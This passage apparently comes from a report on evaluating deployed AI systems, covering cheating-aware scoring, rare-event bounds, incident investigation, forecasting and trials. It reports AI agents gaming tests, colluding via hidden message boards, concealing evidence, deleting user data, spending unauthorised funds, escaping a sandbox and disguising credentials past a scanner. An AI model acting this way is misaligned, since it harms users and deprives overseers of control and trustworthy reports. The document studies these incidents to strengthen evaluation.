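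Fixed rules work well for adding up refunds. A language model can judge whether a reply was misleading, but its answers may vary from run to run, and it may share the biases of the system it is grading. Singapore AISI considers human judgement the most reliable option but too slow to use everywhere, and recommends combining methods.

People should read the transcripts of every apparent breach, every case on which the scorers disagree, and a random sample of the rest. They should also read those of surprisingly good results, because an agent may have found a way to cheat. When METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, it identified more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Poor results can also mislead, because a simple score makes a model that refuses a task look incapable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review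 of 6,390 transcripts that revealed refusals and faulty use of tools.

### Testing the system as people use it

A model's faults can have different consequences once it is part of a product. In Singapore AISI's example, a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. An agent with access to payments might send the wrong refund, or report one it never sent. A model's high score on a public benchmark is little evidence about whether any of these errors will occur.

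Instructions and safeguards can greatly change how an AI system behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test the company built after the break-in to measure how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and harness.

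An evaluator who tested only the bare model would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger to ChatGPT's customers. But testing only ChatGPT would have shown very little about what the same models might do inside OpenAI, where the company ran its hacking evaluations without those protections. The evaluator needs to list and test every set-up in which people use the model, including internal ones. Testing the bare model is still worthwhile because it shows what could happen if the safeguards failed.

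### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different results depending on how it counted cheating. OpenAI had given METR the final model, another version described as "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. To estimate it, METR gives a model software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

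P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1, the model should complete about 73 percent of tasks half as long as its horizon and about 27 percent of tasks twice as long. The hours measure how hard a task is for people, and the model may finish it much faster.

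GPT-5.6 Sol frequently cheated on these tasks. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

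| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting the attempts as failures implies that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, although it may just have used an easier method. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get an answer past the scorer, not the ability to write software.

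METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest, so the result depended mainly on how METR detected and treated cheating. The estimate above 270 hours was well beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. The interval for discarded attempts was too wide to be very useful, since 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thought the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have seen a different rate.

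METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This evidence is reasonable but less independent than METR's own measurement would have been. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's text. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

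Although METR was mainly testing capability, the cheating was also evidence about the model's conduct. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such faults, because this suggested OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to hide them.

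The reassurance depended on OpenAI's monitoring, which had a serious gap. The company was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations during which agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Greenblatt, an unreleased model was the main one involved in that attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises press reports from July that GPT-5.6 Sol had also deleted customers' files and entire databases without their consent.

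### The arithmetic of rare acts

METR saw cheating often enough to study it. Other bad acts may be so rare that they never appear in a test, yet happen many times once millions of people use the system.

Suppose a system commits a forbidden act with probability *p* on each run. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, the evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

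(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the refund agent makes no forbidden payments in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, it would make 10,000 forbidden payments in a million uses.

| Runs with no bad act | 95% upper bound on the rate | Bad acts that bound allows in a million uses |
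|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is the highest rate that is still plausible after the clean runs. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower or even zero. If the agent commits one bad act in the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 percent for 300 runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If an evaluator repeats 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, there are only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Runs also aren't independent when agents influence one another. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be working separately used a shared message board to help each other cheat, as Greenblatt describes.

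The scorer must also catch every bad act. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, so 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 2 percent. The test must represent real use, which means that the tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask, the system doesn't change after the test, and it doesn't behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The evaluator must also count every run. Someone who stops a series at the first bad act and starts again can eventually produce 300 clean runs, unless the act is common.

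An evaluator who can't do thousands of runs can concentrate on the situations where the act is possible. The refund agent can exceed its limit only when a customer is owed more than $100. Suppose such claims make up 2 percent of its work, and it handles 300 of them without a breach. The bound for those claims is 1 percent, so the bound for all its work is 1 percent of 2 percent, or 200 breaches in a million uses. That is 50 times lower than the bound from 300 ordinary runs, but it holds only if the shop has identified every situation in which a breach could happen.

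### Investigating incidents in real use

Some failures are found only because users notice them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown problems from users' responses. If several of the shop's customers wrote "you told me this was already refunded", that would be a good reason to look for false claims of payment. Automatic monitors can also flag an agent's actions, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* cautions that a flag only means those actions need review. A monitor can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems.

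Investigators should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the system. They need the exact version of the model, its instructions and permissions, the full transcripts, and logs from every system the agent reached. Repairs can destroy evidence, as OpenAI's response to early signs of trouble in July shows. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in an internal service that stored software packages. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board that the agents had been keeping there.

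The company later traced the first message to 12 May, so some records survived. Another team had noticed an agent using the board in late May, but the people who handled the outage hadn't understood what the board was. The company resumed its hacking evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. After the full incident came to light, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

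The next task is to reconstruct what happened, preferably from records kept by different organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

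The agents' written reasoning helped explain their actions. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and some agents continued the attack for days after they had answers that would have passed.

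### A faulty environment or a disposition

An investigation should find out whether an agent misbehaved because something was wrong with its environment, because it tends to behave that way, or both. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice. If the payment software reported an error after the first payment had gone through, the agent may have had good reason to try again. The investigator can replay the case with a correct confirmation. If the agent no longer pays twice, the false error probably caused the second payment. If it still does, the investigator can test other models in the same situation to see whether the fault is specific to this model.

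OpenAI found evidence of both causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of the 198 may have been impossible, and the agents had no good way to give up. The agents could also reach the internet through flaws in an environment that was meant to be isolated.

But some agents in the same environment saw what the others were doing and refused to take part, so the environment didn't make the attack inevitable. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced it. This suggests that the model had acquired a disposition to cheat, which fixing the environment would not remove.

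In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, METR proposed a way to investigate such questions. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. An investigation would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with them.

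Investigators would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation of the break-in was of the narrower kind, covering the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. In the full report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that the investigation's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned remedies. They also say that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public therefore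 has good independent evidence of what the agents did that week, but has to rely on OpenAI to explain how training contributed and whether the remedies will work.

### Publishing incidents

OpenAI did not always disclose incidents promptly. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had known for weeks, but had not said publicly, that its agents had used an outside website as a message board. Later that month, OpenAI published six cases under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

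By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most had happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it.

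The agent's reasoning in the hospital case included repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, but it carried on. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. If a grader accepts such answers during training, the model can learn to break the rules, so an investigation should examine the grader as well as the agent. In a separate case on 6 October, a model acting as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

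Reporting rules may not cover cases like these. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents posting on a dormant website caused neither a security breach nor measurable harm, so the incident fitted none of the categories in the EU's code. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't speed up its discovery. The reports also go to regulators rather than the public.

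*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists choices that designers of any reporting system have to make, including who must report, whether to include events that could have caused harm but did not, and what happens after a report arrives. There is a strong case for including such events when an agent misbehaves, because the same conduct could be harmful elsewhere.

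Each published case should include the dates when the incident happened and when the company discovered and disclosed it. It should also describe the system's permissions, what the agent did, the likely cause and any fix. METR found that many public accounts of incidents had too little detail to grade or interpret with confidence. Even detailed accounts would not show how common misbehaviour is, since a company with better monitoring will find more of it. OpenAI would have to publish how many runs it had monitored, and what share of deliberately planted misbehaviour its monitors caught, to turn 19 cases into a rate.

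## Assessing outcomes, projected and actual

Even a complete list of incidents would leave out most of the effects of an AI system, including any benefits. Evaluators can only forecast these effects before release, and although they can measure changes afterward, they still have to work out which ones the system caused. If complaints about refunds fall by a fifth after the shop introduces its agent, the agent may have caused the drop, or the shop may have stopped selling a faulty kettle.

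### Keeping a register of forecasts

A standing body can link forecasts to measurements by keeping a register. Before release, it records each forecast as a probability, with a deadline and the measure that will settle it. After the deadline, someone who didn't make the forecast looks up the measure and scores the forecast. Suppose the shop's board keeps a register for its plan to let the agent handle evening refunds alone. The entries here are invented.

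| Forecast for the first six months | Probability | Measure that settles it | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consumer regulator upholds more than five complaints about refusals | 0.1 | The regulator's published decisions | Did not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| At least half of valid refunds reach the customer within a day | 0.7 | The payment provider's records | Happened | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
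| Evening staff hours fall by at least a third | 0.9 | The payroll | Did not happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The board's score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.30. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so the board did slightly worse, almost entirely because it was so confident about staff hours.

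Three forecasts are too few to show whether the board is good at forecasting. Even if the events were independent and the board's probabilities were exactly right, there would be a 19 percent chance that the unlikely event happened or the very likely one didn't, and either would make the board's score worse than 0.25. A bad forecaster can also score well by luck. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to three independent events that each have a 50 percent chance of happening has a one in eight chance of scoring 0.01.

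Even a long forecasting contest may not show which side is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a season in which ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question on the tournament's scale, but scores varied so much between questions that this margin was no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935).

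The measure has to be precise enough that the scorer cannot be generous. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publicly grades its own predictions. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits earn half credit. Neither figure accounts for how hard the predictions were, so a forecaster could score higher by making only safe ones. The register should therefore also include a simple rival forecast, such as that nothing will change, scored in the same way.

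A forecast can also change the outcome. If the board's worry about complaints leads the supplier to improve the agent, the complaints may never arrive, and the forecaster will look too pessimistic. Each entry should therefore name the version of the system it covers, and the board should make a new forecast after any repair.

### Replaying past conversations

Developers can project how a new model will behave by giving it conversations that people have already had with an older one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced one such method, Deployment Simulation, in June. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. AI graders check the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies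 that show each behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the two rates.

These replays are hard for models to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost all the traditional tests.

OpenAI tried the method on several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times as large. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

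*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the replay method with two simpler ones. It found that replays were much better at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common than OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

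The replays were also compared with a forecast that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 faults but no more accurate overall. They were closer on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed a lot, but on only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't use the replays only where they work well.

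The GPT-5.4 forecasts also did not quite meet the requirements of a strict register. The researchers froze them before looking at the results, but the forecasts used a method that the researchers had changed after GPT-5.4's release.

Many of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't exactly reproduce the live product. Without those differences, Williams and colleagues calculate, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses so that the unreleased model wouldn't act on live systems. When the imitating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time. Without these resources,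 the judge made that mistake 11.6 percent of the time.

Outside evaluators rarely have private conversations to replay, but they can use public ones. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI data. WildChat is therefore accurate enough for a rough independent check.

OpenAI doesn't expect replays of past conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Each replay covers only a single reply, so it can't show how users would react to it, and past conversations may not resemble the ones people will have with a more capable model. OpenAI's main study also excluded business customers and conversations with file attachments.

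A replay forecasts the model's behaviour, but the evaluator still has to estimate how that behaviour affects people. Suppose the shop replays last year's messages and finds that its agent refuses 1 in 200 valid claims. With 50,000 valid claims a year, that makes 250 wrongful refusals. If 40 percent of those customers give up and the rest appeal successfully, 100 people lose their money. The evaluator needs another source for the 40 percent figure, such as a survey of customers whose claims the shop refused in the past.

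### Expert forecasts and scenarios

Experts can forecast effects that don't appear in any conversation log, such as lost jobs or a change in the law. In a 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then and specialists 8.6 percent. But participants overestimated progress in green technology, so an evaluator can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that everything will happen faster than predicted.

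Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and weak evidence suggested that it also beat the no-change rule. A register should therefore combine many people's estimates. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with what people believed about long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting next year's complaints is little reason to trust someone's views about the next fifty years.

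Experts have had mixed results in forecasting AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent, but that forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. But most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who predicted the benchmark scores accurately but assumed that the economy would change just as fast would have overestimated these effects.

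A decision about release needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if the developer releases the system and what will happen if it doesn't. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but how well they handle conditional ones is still unclear. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because once the developer releases the system, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise, so half of the forecast can never be scored. A body that asks the same people many such questions can still score them on the other half. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could supply a long enough record, since it surveys its members every month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

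Scenario analysis follows one chain of events in detail, mainly to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about. For the refund agent, a scenario might begin with a customer discovering that the agent grants a refund whenever someone mentions a lawyer. The trick spreads online, fraud rises, the shop tightens its rules, and honest customers start losing valid claims. Replaying last year's messages would not reveal this problem because nobody knew the trick then.

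Detail makes a scenario seem more likely than it is. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33 percent chance of coming true. A scenario also leaves out every other path. Evaluators can still score parts of it. *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very rapid AI progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. That is a good record so far, but it covers the early steps, and the later ones depend on more assumptions.

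### Which outcomes the AI caused

To attribute an outcome to an AI system, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. The four common methods differ greatly in how well they do this.

| Method | What it can attribute to the AI | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The average effect on the people who took part, compared with whatever the other group used | Unusual participants, or a comparison group that secretly uses AI |
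| Staged release | The effect on the groups that got the system early, if those groups would otherwise have changed like the rest | A developer that starts where it expects success |
| Before-and-after comparison | Usually very little, unless the change is large and sudden | Everything else that changed at the same time |
| Complaint and incident records | A particular harm, if logs connect it to something the system did | Victims who never complain, and a missing count of total uses |

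### A strong trial: breast cancer screening

In a randomised trial, participants are randomly assigned to get the AI or not, so the groups should be alike in other respects. A difference in outcomes too large to be luck is then probably due to the AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

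Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI-supported group, compared with 73.8 percent in the other group (p = 0.031). The false-alarm rate was no higher with AI support, since 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the earlier screening missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, but they did not show that it lowered the rate.

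News coverage made this less clear. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. That figure comes from a difference of 11 cases, 82 with AI and 93 without. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 600,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a difference that small.

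In the trial, screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it (338 versus 262), but only 11 fewer cancers turned up in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have harmed anyone. Until the researchers have followed the women through more screening rounds, the trial is good evidence that AI improves detection but much weaker evidence that it improves health.

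The trial also tested the AI, the radiologists and the rules for sorting images together, so the result can't be attributed to the AI alone. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might get a different result.

### A trial that lost its participants: programmers' productivity

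METR ran a smaller trial to find out whether AI makes programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks first, AI couldn't seem to raise productivity merely by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. The researchers measured the effect as

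*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The programmers had forecast a value of −24 percent, and economists −39 percent. The measured value was +19 percent, which means that tasks took longer with AI. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. An evaluator who had relied on a survey of users would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

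The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 percent for programmers from the original trial (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for new recruits (15 percent less to 9 percent more). But METR judged these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

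Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks that programmers submit, but it can't correct for the ones they withhold. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25 percent overall. If the programmer withholds the five that AI speeds up, a perfectly run trial will show no effect.

Some programmers also worked on something else while their AI agents were running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true time saving. Selection may have affected the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting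 to risk doing without AI. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the slowdown in early 2025 may have been smaller than the trial found.

METR is considering several changes. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but these would be less like real work. It could assign each programmer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them, which would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the trial. But even more people might then refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might keep more participants.

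*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further hazards. People in the comparison group may use AI without permission, the developer may update the model halfway through, and one group's behaviour may affect the other. If the shop randomly assigned half its customers to the agent and half to a human, customers could still swap tips online about what to say. The paper recommends fixing the model version, monitoring whether people follow the rules, and randomising whole teams or classes when their members influence one another. It also sets a stricter p-value threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The mammography trial's p-value of 0.031 would miss that threshold, although the difference in cancers found, 338 against 262, would meet it on a simple calculation.

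### Weaker comparisons

Many organisations can't run a trial, but most can release a system in stages. Suppose the shop introduces its agent in the north in March and in the south in June. Between February and May, complaints in the north fall from 8 to 6 per 1,000 claims. In the south, which still has human staff, they fall from 8 to 7. The change in the south suggests that complaints in the north would have fallen by 1 anyway, so the agent's estimated effect is a fall of 1, not 2. This assumes that complaints would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the agent. If the shop started in the north because the staff there were keen on the agent, that assumption is doubtful. Choosing the order of regions at random takes little effort and makes the assumption much more plausible, especially if there are many regions.

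If the shop had used a before-and-after comparison, it would have credited the agent with the whole fall. Such comparisons can mislead. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that bad behaviour in ChatGPT typically varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. The largest changes tended to come with a new model, so a sudden tenfold jump on release day would still be worth investigating, but a change of 20 percent could easily have another cause.

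Complaints and incident reports are most useful for discovering harms that nobody forecast. They can also establish the cause of a single case. If a customer complains about a refusal and the log contains an invented rule, the agent caused that refusal, although the evaluator should still ask whether staff would have refused the claim too. Totals, such as OpenAI's count of 19 incidents, are hard to interpret, because complaints may double just because the shop had twice as many customers or put a complaint button on its website. The evaluator can call a random sample of customers whose claims the agent refused, whether or not they complained, to estimate how many wrongful refusals went unreported.

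### Slow and diffuse harms

Some harms develop too slowly for any of these methods to catch them in time. The shop's staff may forget how to judge a difficult claim after two years of leaving such claims to the agent, and nobody will notice until the agent fails. The evaluator should measure the staff's skill before release, because a baseline can't be measured later. The shop can also keep a small, randomly chosen group of customers with human staff for several years as a comparison. It would have to end the arrangement if either group did much worse than the other.

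Other harms are spread so thinly that no one has reason to complain. If the agent's wording leads 500,000 customers to accept $2 less than the shop owes them, they lose $1 million in total. A small rise in a rare harm is also hard to detect. An evaluator would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. A large developer has enough users for that, but most outside evaluators would have to rely on the developer's data.

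Once almost everyone uses AI, there may be no unaffected group left for comparison. Evaluators studying its effects on employment or public trust then have to rely on long-term trends and forecasts, which give much weaker evidence about causes. Forecasts can also take years to check. The next questions from the 2022 tournament, including one on how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, will resolve in 2030. Some of the people who wrote the questions may have left by then, so an institution has to keep the register and assign someone to score it.

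### Who counts as affected

An AI system can look good in an evaluation because the evaluation leaves out the people it harms. The refund agent's users are the customers who write to it, but it also affects evening staff who lose shifts, families who buy the unsafe car seat, and honest customers who pay higher prices if fraud increases. METR's productivity trials measured programmers' time, but some participants in the follow-up said the quality of their code or its documentation differed depending on whether they could use AI. For the people who later maintain the software, that difference could matter more than the hours saved.

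The impact assessment should identify the affected groups before release, and the evaluator should choose at least one measure for each, because an average can hide serious harm to one group. Suppose the agent reduces wrongful refusals from 2 percent to 1.5 percent overall. The rate could still have risen to 8 percent for the 5 percent of customers who write little English, while falling to about 1.2 percent for everyone else. The shop can discover this only if it records which customers belong to that group. The Swedish trial didn't collect information on race or ethnicity, so nobody can use it to check whether AI-supported screening works equally well for women of different backgrounds.

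## Deciding how often to evaluate and when a finding expires

An evaluation describes a system as it was on the dates it was tested. Outside evaluators usually test a system shortly before its public release, so their findings don't cover the developer's earlier internal use or any later changes.

### What a single test before release misses

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before the public can. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. An evaluator who waits for a release will never test a model that stays internal, such as the one OpenAI holds mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they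 start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

A system also changes after release. If the shop's supplier connects the refund agent to a tool that issues vouchers, the agent could give a customer $100 in cash and another $40 in vouchers, which no earlier test would have covered.

Other faults appear only during long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Existing tests had missed several kinds of misconduct that emerged once staff began using it. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying.

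In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in, and posted on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Safeguards that judged one action at a time could miss such conduct, because each step might look acceptable by itself.

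OpenAI paused access in response. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

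The replays are modest evidence that the repair worked, because there were few of them and a model doesn't always repeat its misbehavior in a replay. The episode is better evidence for releasing a system in stages, since OpenAI could stop after a few people had used the model. It also quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already used the method in their own entries.

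### A schedule with three layers

No evaluator can examine everything all the time. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. The table adapts their three layers for a standing body that evaluates several developers.

| Layer | What it examines | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deep review | How the developer decides on releases, handles incidents, protects its systems and monitors its own agents | Every six or twelve months |
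| Triggered review | The system or decision that has changed | Soon after an event on an agreed list |
| Automated checks | Scores on a fixed set of tests, the model's version and settings, and unusual patterns of use | Every night |

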